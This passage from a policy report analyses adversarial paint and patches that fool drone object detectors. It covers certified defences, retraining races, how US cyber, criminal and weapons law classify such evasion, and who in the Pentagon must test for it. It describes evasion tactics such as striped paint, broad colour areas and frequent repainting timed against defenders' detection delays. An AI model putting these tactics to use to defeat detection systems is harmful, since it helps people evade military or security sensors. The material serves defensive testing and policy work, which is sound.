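PatchCleanser tests the minority label, "truck", rather than accepting the majority label, "bush". It keeps the mask over parts 3–5 in place and adds each of the other masks in turn. The first mask hides the patch throughout, so the classifier outputs "truck" every time and PatchCleanser accepts that label.

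An attacker who knows the method might design the patch so that the mask over parts 5–7 produces "bus", another minority answer. But when the software adds the mask over parts 3–5 to that picture, it covers the patch and the answer changes to "truck". Because the answers differ, the software rejects "bus".

The proof depends on a check of the clean picture. The software applies each of the four masks alone and in all six possible pairs, making ten masked pictures. If the classifier labels all ten "truck", no patch up to two parts wide can change the final label. Wherever the patch lies, one mask hides it completely, so any picture with this mask applied matches one of the ten already checked. "Truck" therefore passes the second round, and any false minority label fails when this mask is added.

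Many pictures fail the check because two masks can hide six of the nine parts, leaving only a third of the truck visible. On ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday pictures, PatchCleanser correctly classified 83.9 percent of clean images and could certify 62.1 percent against a square patch covering 2 percent of the image. The certified rate was measured on a labelled test set. In the field, pictures have no labels, so the software cannot tell whether the guarantee applies to the picture it is processing. *MRCert* (2026), published in October, addresses how to certify pictures after deployment, when they may already contain a patch.

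A patch covering 2 percent of the picture is also small compared with one that could fit on a truck roof. At a ground sample distance of 10 centimetres, a truck 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide fills 2,000 pixels, and a two-metre square patch covers 400 of them, or 20 percent. Two masks, each at least as large as the patch, could hide 40 percent or more of the truck, so the share of certifiable pictures would probably be much lower than for a 2 percent patch.

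The masks also take computing time, since two rounds with 36 masks could require up to 36 × 36 = 1,296 runs of the model for one picture. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round in which several masks cover every possible patch position, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. It reports certifying up to 13.4 percentage points more pictures than PatchCleanser. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified accuracy of 70 and 74 percent on ImageNet with two networks, again for a 2 percent patch, but certifying more pictures involves a trade-off with false alerts.

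These newer results come from everyday pictures, not aerial images, and the methods assign labels without locating objects. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certification to pictures that need several labels, which is closer to a scene with many vehicles, but it still does not produce bounding boxes. ObjectSeeker, one of the certified defences for detectors, reached an average precision of 69 against a single patch on YOLOv3 in tests by Zheng and colleagues, while the best uncertified defence reached 87. ObjectSeeker also needs much more computation as the number of patches grows.

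An attacker can exceed the limits of the proof by using a larger patch, or more patches, than the defender allowed for. The guarantee does not cover paint over the whole vehicle.

### Several scales and many frames

A less demanding defence relies on patches working only over a limited range of sizes. Zhang and colleagues recommend enlarging and shrinking each picture, running models trained for different target sizes, and combining the results. They consider it extremely unlikely that one patch would work at every scale. If the models disagree, the system can flag the picture for a person to check.

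Shrinking the image is more useful than enlarging it, because enlarging adds no detail. From a height of 20 metres, with a ground sample distance of 2.8 centimetres, an eight-metre truck is about 286 pixels long and a two-metre patch is 71 pixels wide. At a quarter of the original width and height, the truck is still 71 pixels long, but the patch has only 18 pixels across for its pattern. Shrinking should have a similar effect to flying higher, and the patches on RAND's Jeep stopped working above about 30 metres.

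Running a detector at full, half and quarter size means processing 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 1.31 times as many pixels. Even a drone can handle this, but separate models for each scale would also need memory and training, and every extra model can raise its own false alarms. Zhang and colleagues do not report a trial of the method. An attacker could respond with broad areas of colour, which remain visible when the image is shrunk. The nearly uniform strips in Woo and Lee's image files lowered the detector's score considerably, so a pattern doesn't need fine detail to have an effect.

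Software can also combine weak evidence from video by following a possible object across frames and averaging its scores. Suppose a patched truck scores 0.45 on average and a bush 0.20, both with a standard deviation of 0.20. A threshold halfway between them, at 0.325, misclassifies each about 27 percent of the time in single frames. Averaging 16 independent frames reduces the standard deviation to 0.05 and the error rate to less than 1 percent.

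Neighbouring frames are strongly correlated, however, so 16 frames from one angle may provide little more information than one. To get more information, the drone has to change its angle or distance, which takes time and fuel. The attacker can prepare for this by computing the pattern for the worst views as well as the average one, as Lou and colleagues did in their work on cars, or by parking under trees after a short drive.

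### Spare models and scrambled pixels

Defenders can also try to make the attacker's knowledge out of date. Zhang and colleagues tested what they call shelved models. The defender splits the training data into several parts, trains a model on each, puts one into service and keeps the others in reserve. If an attacker steals the model in use, the defender replaces it with one the attacker has never seen.

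In an experiment with small images, Zhang and colleagues found that splitting the training data among several models made each one much less accurate under attack. A model trained on all the data was correct 18 percent of the time under a black-box attack, while three models trained on a third of the data each were correct only 10 to 12 percent of the time, about the level of random guessing. Zhang and colleagues recommend using many weaker models only if theft is likely.

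Training every spare model on the full data would avoid this weakness, but the models would then resemble each other. A stolen model would help an attacker fool a spare of the same design, much as the training data and the network's design helped the attacker in RAND's other tests. Swapping to a different design may work better, since Yan and colleagues' clothing patterns sometimes transferred poorly even between closely related models such as YOLOv8 and YOLOv9. The defender would need to test such pairs in advance, because other pairs shared far more weaknesses.

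Zhang and colleagues also tried scrambling the pixels in a way that would be hard for an attacker to copy. The model learns from scrambled pictures, so a pattern computed on normal ones has much less effect. But this type of network recognises objects from groups of neighbouring pixels. Scrambling breaks up those groups, which reduced the model's accuracy by about 20 percent. The loss could be worse for a detector, which has to locate an object as well as name it. The method also depends on secrecy, and an opponent who recovers a working drone may recover the scrambling rule with it.

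### The race between retraining and repainting

If an attack succeeds anyway, the defender can retrain the model. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the contest over radar in the Second World War, in which each side tried to notice quickly that the other had defeated a device and to replace it. They give rough times for each step:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Noticing the attack | Highly variable |
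| Developing a software fix, countermeasure or new tactic | Days to weeks |
| Updating the software | Hours |
| Training personnel | Weeks |

Noticing an attack may be the slowest step, because there is no limit on how long it can take. When a detector misses a truck, it produces no alarm to investigate. Zhang and colleagues say that discovery depends on luck, how often people make spot checks, or statistical warnings. Decoys are easier to notice because they produce false alarms.

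If one discarded video clip in 10,000 shows a disguised truck, and analysts check 500 discarded clips a day at random, they will find such a truck about once every 20 days. They may need several before they recognise a new disguise, and then they have to collect and label pictures of it. Todd Humphreys estimated that striped trucks would require thousands of pictures, which suggests that this step could take up many of the days or weeks in the table, unless engineers can add the new paint to old pictures by computer.

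The painter needs far less time. Nobody would repaint a patch the size of a football field every few days, but a truck takes only an afternoon. If the painter introduces a new pattern every *R* days and the defender needs *N* days to notice it, *D* to prepare a fix and *U* to install it, the pattern works for this share of the time:

(*N* + *D* + *U*) / *R*, up to a maximum of 1

If defenders take 14 days to notice a new pattern, 7 days to prepare a fix and 6 hours to install it, an attacker who changes the pattern every 30 days has one that works 71 percent of the time. Installing the fix in one hour instead of six lowers that figure by less than one percentage point, while noticing the pattern after 2 days instead of 14 lowers it to 31 percent. In this example, spending on spot checks would therefore help more than spending on a faster update system.

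The formula assumes that retraining defeats the current pattern completely but does nothing against the next one. Zhang and colleagues support the first assumption, saying that updating a model against a specific example is often trivial once it is found. Training on many patterns can also prepare a system for an unfamiliar one, but not reliably. Zheng and colleagues retrained several patch-finding defences on a large, varied collection of patches and tested them on two kinds it did not include. Against one kind, a defence called SAC improved from an average precision of 4 to 71, while another, Adyolo, improved only from 18 to 22.

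### What a reviewer gets to see

A person looking at a patched truck usually still sees a truck. People rely heavily on outlines and can also use wheel tracks, shadows and the direction of the road. They also notice oddities that a detector has no class for, such as a bright sheet on a roof in the middle of a forest. To fool both the detector and a human reviewer, an attacker has to either make the computed pattern look ordinary, which weakens it against the detector, or hide the truck under a net.

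Reviewers can only correct errors that appear on their screens. If they check little besides positive detections, as in the scenario Zhang and colleagues describe, review offers little protection against an attack that hides a target.

One remedy is to send uncertain detections to a person. In the earlier example of 100 trucks, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 added 10 trucks and 50 false alarms, so a reviewer who checks every detection between the two thresholds looks at 60 pictures to find those 10 trucks. This reviewer would see a truck whose score a patch had lowered from 0.82 to 0.45, but would miss one whose score had dropped to 0.2. Random checks of discarded frames can occasionally catch the missed truck. Zhang and colleagues also recommend that people monitor the models for patterns of failure, such as trucks suddenly no longer being detected on a road where they used to appear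 every day.

An attack drone may have no human reviewer. If an operator has already chosen the target, the pattern can succeed only by breaking the software's lock on it. A drone searching an area on its own with its radio link jammed discards frames that nobody else has seen. If it finds nothing and crashes, the footage of a disguised truck it missed may also be lost, leaving engineers with no warning that the disguise worked and no images for retraining.

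## What cyber definitions count as an attack

Suppose the drone returns with its footage, and an analyst spots a striped truck that the detector did not report. She passes the case to the army's computer security team, which looks for break-ins, altered files and interrupted services. It will find none of these.

### A painted truck goes through the checks

The detector gave the truck a score of 0.40, below its threshold of 0.50. The security team works through its usual questions.

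| Question | How the team checks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone log in without permission? | Compares the accounts in the log with the list of permitted users | No |
| Did anything unusual cross the network? | Compares connections and data volumes with those of a normal day | No |
| Did anyone alter the model? | Compares the model file's hash with the one recorded at installation | No |
| Did anyone alter the picture? | Verifies the digital signature that the camera attached to the frame | No |
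| Did the system stop or slow down? | Compares the frames processed per second with the usual rate | No |

A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file's contents. If an intruder changes even one of the model's internal numbers, the hash changes. The signature likewise reveals changes to a picture, and also shows which camera took it. It would expose the faint overlay that the TNO researchers computed if the attacker added it after the camera signed the frame, but it can't expose the stripes, because they were on the truck when the camera recorded it.

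All five checks compare the system with its own earlier or permitted state. The failure shows up only when somebody who knows a truck was on the road checks the output against that fact. Testers know about the truck because they parked it there, but an army at war may learn of it from another sensor or a prisoner, or may never find out.

A model poisoned before installation can also pass such checks, because the recorded hash is that of the poisoned file. But an investigator may still find the altered pictures or labels in the training data, whereas in the case of the painted truck, the attacker altered only the truck.

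A single miss also proves little, because detectors miss ordinary trucks too. Suppose a detector misses 30 percent of green trucks and 60 percent of striped ones. About half of the striped trucks it misses would probably have been missed in green too, and analysts can't tell from the logs which ones. They can see the paint's effect only in the miss rate. If they know of 20 striped trucks and the detector missed 12, they have good reason to suspect the paint, because the detector would miss 12 or more of 20 green trucks only about once in 200 such samples. A reporting system built around single events has no obvious way to record a raised miss rate.

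### The American definitions

US federal agencies use the definition of an incident in the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*. It covers any occurrence that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the "integrity, confidentiality, or availability of information or an information system", and any violation of law or security policies. NIST's *Computer Security Incident* shows that the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for US military and intelligence computers, uses the same wording in the 2022 edition of its glossary, CNSSI 4009.

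This definition does not mention access or a network. It also does not exclude weapons, because the statute's national security systems include information systems that involve equipment integral to a weapon. Whether it covers the painted truck depends mostly on the word "integrity", which the statute defines as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", including authenticity. The picture of the truck is unmodified and authentic, so its integrity is intact.

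But the definition also protects the integrity of an information *system*, and the statute does not separately define system integrity. A lawyer could argue that a detector has lost its integrity when an opponent makes it report an empty road, even if all its parts are intact. The lawyer could also point to availability, which the statute defines as timely and reliable access to and use of information, because the army had the picture but could not reliably use it to find the truck.

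The phrase "without lawful authority" is a problem for both arguments. Unlike an intruder, who needs the owner's permission to enter a computer and does not have it, a soldier does not need the drone owner's permission to paint his own truck. The law of war also allows camouflage.

The glossary's definition of a cyber attack is narrower. NIST's *Cyber Attack* uses wording that the committee took from Joint Publication 3-12, the US armed forces' doctrine on cyberspace operations. It covers "actions taken in cyberspace" that cause noticeable degradation, disruption or destruction there, or manipulation that leads to denial in a physical domain. The effect of the painted truck fits this definition quite well, since the detector performs worse and the drone's operator loses a target, but the painting happens outside cyberspace.

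According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023), the Pentagon defines cyberspace as interdependent networks of information technology and the data in them, including "embedded processors and controllers". A drone's onboard computer is therefore arguably part of cyberspace, and the error occurs inside it. But the soldier paints a truck, which is not part of any network. Painting the truck would count as an action in cyberspace only if light entering the drone's lens were treated as input that the soldier sends to the computer.

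An act can fall under cyber doctrine even when it is carried out physically close to the target. The current edition of the publication, from December 2022, is available only to people with Pentagon access cards, but DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023) reports that it recognises operations that require cyber forces to deploy physically. Soldiers who carry a transmitter close to an enemy's wireless network might be conducting such an operation, but soldiers who carry paint to a truck at the same spot would not be.

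*Distinguishing Electromagnetic Attack from Offensive Cyberspace Actions* (Olson, Catudal and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, addresses a similar boundary question for radio signals. Paint fits electronic warfare no better than it fits cyber attack because, unlike a transmitter, it sends nothing to the opponent's equipment.

The older 2015 edition of the committee's glossary, which NIST also reproduces, defined a cyber incident as actions taken "through the use of an information system or network" that have an adverse effect on a system or its data. Read literally, this definition depends on the attacker's means, so it covers a patch computed on a laptop but not stripes painted by eye, even if both lower the truck's score to 0.40. The drafters presumably meant the route by which an attack reaches its victim, in which case neither pattern qualifies.

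### The Pentagon's own policy

The Pentagon's main cybersecurity policy is the Department of Defense instruction *Cybersecurity* (2014), which applies to all of the department's information technology. The *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, from the Pentagon information centre CSIAC, still listed it in November 2025. The instruction adopts a definition from a 2008 presidential directive. In NIST's glossary entry *CS*, cybersecurity is defined as preventing damage to computers and communications, protecting them and restoring them, to ensure properties such as availability and integrity. The painted truck therefore raises the same question about integrity as it does under the statute.

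The instruction is stricter about defence during operations. It defines cyberspace defence as actions "taken within cyberspace" to defeat threats that have breached a system's security measures or are about to. On this reading, the people who conduct cyberspace defence have no threat to act against, even if they know about the truck, because painting it breaches no security measures.

The instruction's rules on managing risk are much broader. They require the department to manage "weaknesses or flaws inherent in the IT" and vulnerabilities caused by faulty design, configuration or use. A detector that finds trucks partly because they are green has a flaw of this kind. Under the instruction, a programme manager therefore has grounds to deal with the weakness before the detector enters service, but a cyber-defence team has little reason to open a case when an opponent exploits it.

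The table compares the definitions.

| Definition | Requires access? | Requires a network or computer as the means? | Requires harm to data or code? | Does it cover the painted truck? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, in the statute and the 2022 glossary | No | No | Requires a risk to integrity, confidentiality or availability, or a broken rule | Only if a system's integrity includes correct output |
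| Cyber attack, in the 2022 glossary and joint doctrine | Not explicitly | Yes, an action in cyberspace | No, degradation is enough | No |
| Attack, in the 2022 glossary | No | No | No, an attempt to degrade is enough | Arguably |
| Cyber incident, in the 2015 glossary | No | Yes | No, an adverse effect is enough | No, if the paint involved no computer |
| Cybersecurity, in the Pentagon instruction | No | No | Concerns damage and the loss of listed properties | Only if integrity includes correct output |
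| Cyberspace defence, in the Pentagon instruction | Requires a breach or the threat of one | Yes, defence within cyberspace | No | No |

None of the six definitions explicitly requires anyone to have logged in. Comiter is right that evasion needs no hacking, but that doesn't mean every official definition excludes it. Any definition that clearly excludes the truck does so because of where or how the opponent acted.

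### How far "degrade" could reach

The broadest definition in the table is NIST's for "attack" on its own, which covers any kind of malicious activity that attempts to "disrupt, deny, degrade, or destroy information system resources or the information itself", or to collect them. A detector's ability to find trucks is arguably one of those resources, and the stripes are an attempt to degrade it.

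Earlier joint doctrine treated degradation as measurable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine* (2014) quotes a passage on degrading the operation of a target "by a specified level for a specified time". In the invented example of two drone operators, stripes halved the share of trucks that the software flagged, and the loss would last until engineers retrained the model. The passage also mentions changing an adversary's information to support a commander's objectives, which fairly describes camouflage. But the passage deals with attacks in cyberspace, so whether it covers the stripes still depends on where the soldier acted.

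The plain definition of "attack", by contrast, is too broad. If stripes painted on a vehicle degrade an information system, so do a camouflage net, a smoke grenade and a row of trees that the driver parks under. An army that counted all of these would have to record nearly every hidden vehicle as an attack on its computers, and its security team would learn little from the records. The word "malicious" does not narrow the definition much, because a driver who parks under a tree has the same purpose as one who paints stripes.

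One workable limit would be to count an evasion as an attack only if a person looking at the same frame can find the truck. A net hides the truck from both the person and the software because the camera never records the information needed to find it. Stripes leave that information in the image, but the model fails to use it. Engineers can repair only the second failure inside the information system.

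This test has awkward consequences. A plywood launcher that fools both an analyst and a detector would count as ordinary deception, even if its builder meant to fool the detector. At a coarse ground sample distance, a person might also miss the truck, and it would be unclear whether the paint or the resolution hid it. But a reviewer can apply the test to a stored frame in a few seconds, without establishing what the opponent intended.

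### Fooling a computer under US criminal law

Lawyers have argued over the same boundary in criminal cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US statute against hacking. Rulings under the act show how courts distinguish between breaking into a computer and fooling one, though the act would not be used against enemy soldiers who camouflage their trucks. It also affects researchers who test detectors they don't own.

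The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It also prohibits knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a protected computer without authorisation.

In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) applied the act to several invented cases. In one, the founder of a driverless-car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars read them as speed limits, causing a crash that injures someone. A prosecutor could argue that the founder caused the sign to transmit information to the car. Courts have stretched the word "transmission" before, for example by applying the act to a man who jammed an emergency dispatch centre's radio system (*United States v. Mitra*). Calo and colleagues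 add that the act would almost certainly apply if the founder had caused the same crash by breaking into the car and altering its firmware.

They think the defence has an equally good case. The founder did not bypass any security measure, and they call it a stretch to treat a small change in the visible world as a transmission comparable to a denial-of-service attack. They cite *United States v. Kane*, about a gambler who discovered that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it register a win. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but declined to hold him liable under the act because he had not circumvented anything.

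Their next case shows why they worry about a broad reading. A shoplifter wears make-up that makes a shop's face-recognition system mistake her for somebody else, although people still recognise her. Legally this looks much like the stop sign, because she too has changed what a camera sees to mislead the software. If a court convicted the founder in the stop-sign case, it would be hard to explain why a person who wears such make-up for privacy has done nothing wrong. The act also requires no minimum damage when the target is a government computer used for national security. Calo and colleagues suggest that after such a conviction, wearing the make-up past airport security cameras might be a crime.

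A smuggler who painted stripes on a truck to get past a detector at the border would be in a similar position. The government owns the detector's camera and uses it for security, so a prosecutor might not have to prove a particular loss. The case would depend on whether painting the stripes counts as transmitting information and whether the detector's error counts as damage.

Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) reached a firmer conclusion about evasion in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*. They compared eight kinds of attack with the two provisions. At the time, courts disagreed about what counted as unauthorised access. Some held that breaking a website's terms of service could qualify, while others required the user to get past a technical barrier. The table gives Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues' view of whether six of the attacks break the law.

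| Attack | Unauthorised access, narrow reading | Unauthorised access, broad reading | Damage by transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No | No |
| Stealing a model through queries | No | Possible | No |
| Poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |
| Reprogramming a model through queries | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tampering with the model's supply chain | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting flaws in the underlying software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

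Evasion is the only one of the eight attacks with "no" in every column. Siva Kumar and colleagues reason that the attacker does not get past any barrier, break any of the usual terms of service, or delete or corrupt anything. They write that the system is "only tricked into providing an incorrect response".

Siva Kumar and colleagues assume an attacker who pays for an online image-recognition service and sends it queries. A soldier with a paintbrush has no account and submits nothing to the computer, so he has a stronger case for being outside the access provision. In 2021, the Supreme Court largely adopted the narrow reading in *Van Buren v. United States*, as Siva Kumar and colleagues had expected. The decision moved US law further towards defining hacking in terms of barriers.

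Siva Kumar and colleagues are less convincing on damage. They find that reprogramming a model impairs the system's integrity but that evasion does not. Reprogramming means sending a model special queries that make it do a job its owner did not intend, such as solving the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Both attacks leave the model's internal numbers unchanged and rely on unusual input. Both impair integrity if it includes doing the job the owner intended, and neither does if it means only that nobody has altered the data or code.

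Calo and colleagues recommend limiting prosecutors' discretion, exempting research on the resilience of AI systems and giving companies incentives to build systems that are harder to fool. They do not want courts to treat every trick as hacking. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, could treat a product's weakness against known tricks as an unfair practice without deciding that tricking is hacking. Similarly, a military buyer can require a supplier to show that a detector finds striped trucks without first settling whether the paint is a cyber attack.

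### Security texts that name evasion

Most AI security specialists regard evasion as part of their field. NIST's 2025 taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal as well as by stage. It classifies evasion as an integrity violation because the attacker makes the system perform badly at its task and produce the output the attacker wants. By that standard, the painted truck is an integrity violation even though it alters no files.

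NIST therefore publishes two meanings of "integrity." In its security *Glossary*, much of which comes from older standards and federal law, the word mainly concerns improper changes to information, while in the taxonomy it concerns whether the model still does its job. NIST last updated the *Glossary* in November 2026 and warns against treating its entries as official or preferred definitions for a particular field. A security officer using the *Glossary* and an AI engineer using the taxonomy could disagree about whether the same missed truck was an integrity violation.

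Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The attacks that developers must address where appropriate include inputs designed to make a model err, which the article calls "adversarial examples or model evasion". Because the article covers outputs, nobody has to prove that the attacker altered data or code. But the act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. A company that makes a civilian high-risk camera system may therefore have to consider printed patches, but the act does not require this of a company that makes attack drones.

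MITRE, which ran the APRICOT experiments with printed patches, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue lists model evasion as a technique, with physical examples, and has an entry called "Physical Environment Access" for an attacker who can influence the place where a system collects its data. ATLAS keeps the traditional idea that an attacker needs access, but extends access from the computer to the scene in front of the camera. By this definition, a soldier who paints his own truck on his own side of the front has access to the enemy's model. This is an odd use of the word "access", but it gives security staff a standard label for such cases.

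### A vulnerability without a product

Security organisations have also tried to record the weakness itself. CERT/CC, a federally funded US centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, issued vulnerability note 425163. Siva Kumar and colleagues quote its title as "Machine learning classifiers trained via gradient descent are vulnerable to arbitrary misclassification attack". Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network, so the note applies to nearly every modern detector.

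Most vulnerability notes cover a flaw in a specific product, which its owner can fix by installing an update. This one concerns a training method that thousands of products share, and no supplier can patch it. The note records the weakness as a security problem, but an administrator who searches for the detector's name and version number would not find the note.

A narrower case fitted the system better because the filter involved had an owner who could name the product and work on a fix. Two researchers copied the model behind Proofpoint, a commercial email filter, and tested messages against the copy until they knew how to write emails that the real filter would let through. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, this was the first exploited weakness in a machine-learning system to enter the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public register.

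Armies could record evasion in the same way. An entry might include the flaw, such as version 7 of a truck detector missing vehicles with broad black and white stripes, the measured loss in detection, and the retrained version that corrects it. The list would have to stay secret, because an opponent could use it to decide how to paint vehicles. RAND's estimates of how long a fix takes suggest that many entries would be out of date within weeks, when the opponent changes the pattern.

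### Hacking and spoofing at the United Nations

Diplomats have touched on the same question in talks on autonomous weapons. In 2019, the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security and other safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing".

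The principle names spoofing alongside hacking, which extends cybersecurity beyond break-ins. In common usage, however, spoofing means supplying false data, such as a counterfeit satellite-navigation signal that gives a drone a false position. A camera that films a striped truck receives correct data. An aircraft painted on a runway is closer to spoofing, because it is meant to look like a real aircraft on camera, but the pixels still accurately show what is on the ground. A government could argue that "data spoofing" covers any deliberate deception of a sensor, including by paint, though another could respond that the words "cyber-security" and "data" exclude it.

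The principle also calls only for states to consider these safeguards, and it sets no test or required level of performance, so the choice of reading makes little practical difference. It would matter more if a binding agreement used the same phrase.

### Wording and practice

The wording explains part of the gap. The definitions of cyber attack and cyberspace defence, which cyber forces follow in operations, fairly clearly exclude the painted truck. The statutory definition of an incident and the Pentagon's definition of cybersecurity could include it if the people who apply them accept NIST's newer meaning of integrity. Congress could settle the matter by adding a few words to the statute, for example that an incident includes deliberately causing a system to err through its inputs.

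Such an amendment would probably change little by itself. The five checks on the painted truck would still pass, so no alarm would start the incident-handling process set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's department-wide manual, *Cyber Incident Handling Program* (2012). An analyst who did notice the truck might reasonably report it as a detector fault or as news about enemy camouflage. Either report could reach the engineers sooner than a cyber incident report would, if somebody has the job of passing it on.

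Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how people apply the definitions. The definitions allow the Pentagon to treat a detector's response to unusual paint as a flaw it has to manage, and its cybersecurity instruction already calls for security requirements in both developmental and operational testing. Some remedies can also come from outside cyber policy. The US directive on autonomous weapons and DARPA's SABER programme, which builds teams to attack military AI, both address the problem through testing, where the testers know a truck is on the road even if the detector misses it.

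## Who is responsible and what gets tested

After the analyst spots the striped truck, she has to find an office that will deal with it. Cyber defenders, electronic-warfare units, deception planners, the Pentagon's AI office, programme managers and operational testers all have related duties. Official documents show the limits of most of these duties.

### Cyber teams, jammers and deception planners

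Waltzman and Szayna (2019), in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, argued that computer emergency teams were not ready to handle these attacks, although such teams are an obvious first choice because the error happens in software. Like Comiter, the two RAND researchers pointed out that fooling a model requires no unauthorised access. In one experiment, rotating a revolver in a scene made the software label it a mousetrap. Waltzman and Szayna thought such attacks would be "beyond the experience" of the teams' staff and wanted the teams to add people with different skills.

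The Pentagon's chief information officer sets rules for its software and concentrates on how people write code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires developers to review AI-generated code as carefully as any other code, keep non-public information out of unapproved chatbots and record which models they used. These rules help protect a detector's code, but none of the reported provisions covers what might appear in front of its camera.

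Electronic-warfare units deal with deceived sensors. In its 2025 call for proposals for the SABER programme, DARPA defines electronic warfare as the use of directed energy to control the electromagnetic environment or degrade sensors. A painted truck falls outside this definition because it only reflects sunlight. Corner reflectors also emit nothing, but they are a borderline case because electronic-warfare crews have long used passive devices such as chaff, the metal strips that aircraft drop to confuse radar.

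Deception planners probably know more about paint, nets and dummies than anyone else in an army. They could play the adversary when their army tests its own detectors, but they have no duty to correct those detectors, because US joint doctrine defines military deception as misleading an adversary's decision-makers.

Waltzman and Szayna wrote that the Pentagon gave the team that started Maven in 2017 no explicit mandate to work out how to detect and counter attempts to mislead its models, and called this a lost opportunity.

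### What directive 3000.09 requires

The remaining candidates have duties under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that steers itself over the last 500 metres to a truck its pilot has chosen is semi-autonomous.

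Both kinds must go through testing that gives sufficient confidence that they will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive lists decoys, spoofing and other enemy countermeasures, as well as cyber attacks, among the causes of failure. Painting a truck is realistic and practicable, so the requirement covers it whether or not it counts as a cyber attack.

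The directive divides the work among several offices:

| Office | Duty that could cover painted vehicles | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The armed service that develops the weapon | Makes its AI resilient against "adversarial attacks and spoofing", tests it and monitors it in service | Tests a system that it also wants to field |
| The under secretary for research and engineering | Oversees standards for developmental testing and minimum thresholds for reliability | Has an explicit duty to oversee concrete, testable requirements only for the parts that are not AI |
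| The AI office | Evaluates AI in weapons and issues guidance on how to test it | Advises and guides, but does not run each programme's tests |
| The operational test office | Sets standards for realistic trials and evaluates results, including under adversary action | Approves test plans only for major programmes and others under its oversight |

When an American weapon misses painted trucks, the military service is responsible, and in practice the weapon's programme manager handles the problem. This contradicts the claim that no office is responsible for dealing with such attacks, at least for weapons.

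The claim is stronger for other systems, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. It would cover a detector on an armed drone but not the same detector on an unarmed reconnaissance drone, even if the reconnaissance drone passes its detections to an artillery battery. It is arguable whether the directive covers Maven. Maven helps users choose and strike targets, and the directive treats pointing out potential targets to operators as a function of semi-autonomous weapons, but Maven is a software platform that carries no weapon.

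Even for weapons, the directive is stricter about wrong attacks than about missed targets. It defines minimising failure as reducing "unintended engagements" to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. An unintended engagement is a use of force against something the commander or operator did not mean to attack. A drone strike on a civilian truck counts, and a strike on a plywood launcher arguably does too, but a drone that flies past a striped truck has not engaged anything.

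After a weapon enters service, its owner must watch for changes in its surroundings that call for further tests. The stated purpose is again to avoid unintended engagements and to resist interference by unauthorised parties. Soldiers who paint their own truck would not normally count as unauthorised parties. A programme manager could therefore monitor false positives closely, largely ignore a rise in missed trucks, and still claim to have followed that paragraph.

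The rule for testing AI has another weak point, because it requires testers to verify that the AI is "robust according to design requirements". If those requirements specify a detection rate for trucks in standard colours, a detector can pass without being tested on stripes. The general rule about countermeasures should prevent this, but it does not list any countermeasures or set a pass mark, so the people who write the requirements decide how strict it is.

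### How much confidence is sufficient

The first version of the Department of Defense directive, issued in 2012, required testing to ensure that weapons would work against "adaptive adversaries", but that clause did not mention countermeasures. The 2023 version added countermeasures and replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence". Scharre (2023) called the new wording "a softer requirement".

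It is softer, but it more accurately describes what a trial can establish. A trial can support a statement such as "with 95 percent confidence, this paint hides fewer than 5 percent of trucks", but no number of flights can ensure that a detector will find every painted truck. The directive does not specify either percentage.

Two of the policy's provisions affect how quickly the military can field a retrained model after an opponent repaints its equipment. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. The policy also requires a new senior review for some modified autonomous weapons, including those expected to face substantially different countermeasures from the ones officials considered earlier. This review could be a useful safeguard if the opponent's camouflage changes completely, but it could also delay a fix that engineers finish in a few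 days. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and semi-autonomous weapons do not need it.

The wording may change again. *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (AP, 2026) reports that a presidential memo of 5 June required an updated directive on autonomous weapons. The memo calls for AI that is reliable, robust and "protected from unauthorized interference" (Edwards, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, 2026). "Robust" could cover a detector that finds painted trucks, but "unauthorized interference" has the problem already described. If the update relied on those terms and dropped the phrase about countermeasures, it would weaken the clearest existing basis for testing against paint.

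The quality of these tests matters more as people hand more decisions to AI. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 that foresees systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The human in such a system still depends on the detector to detect a truck.

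### A smaller test office and a new command

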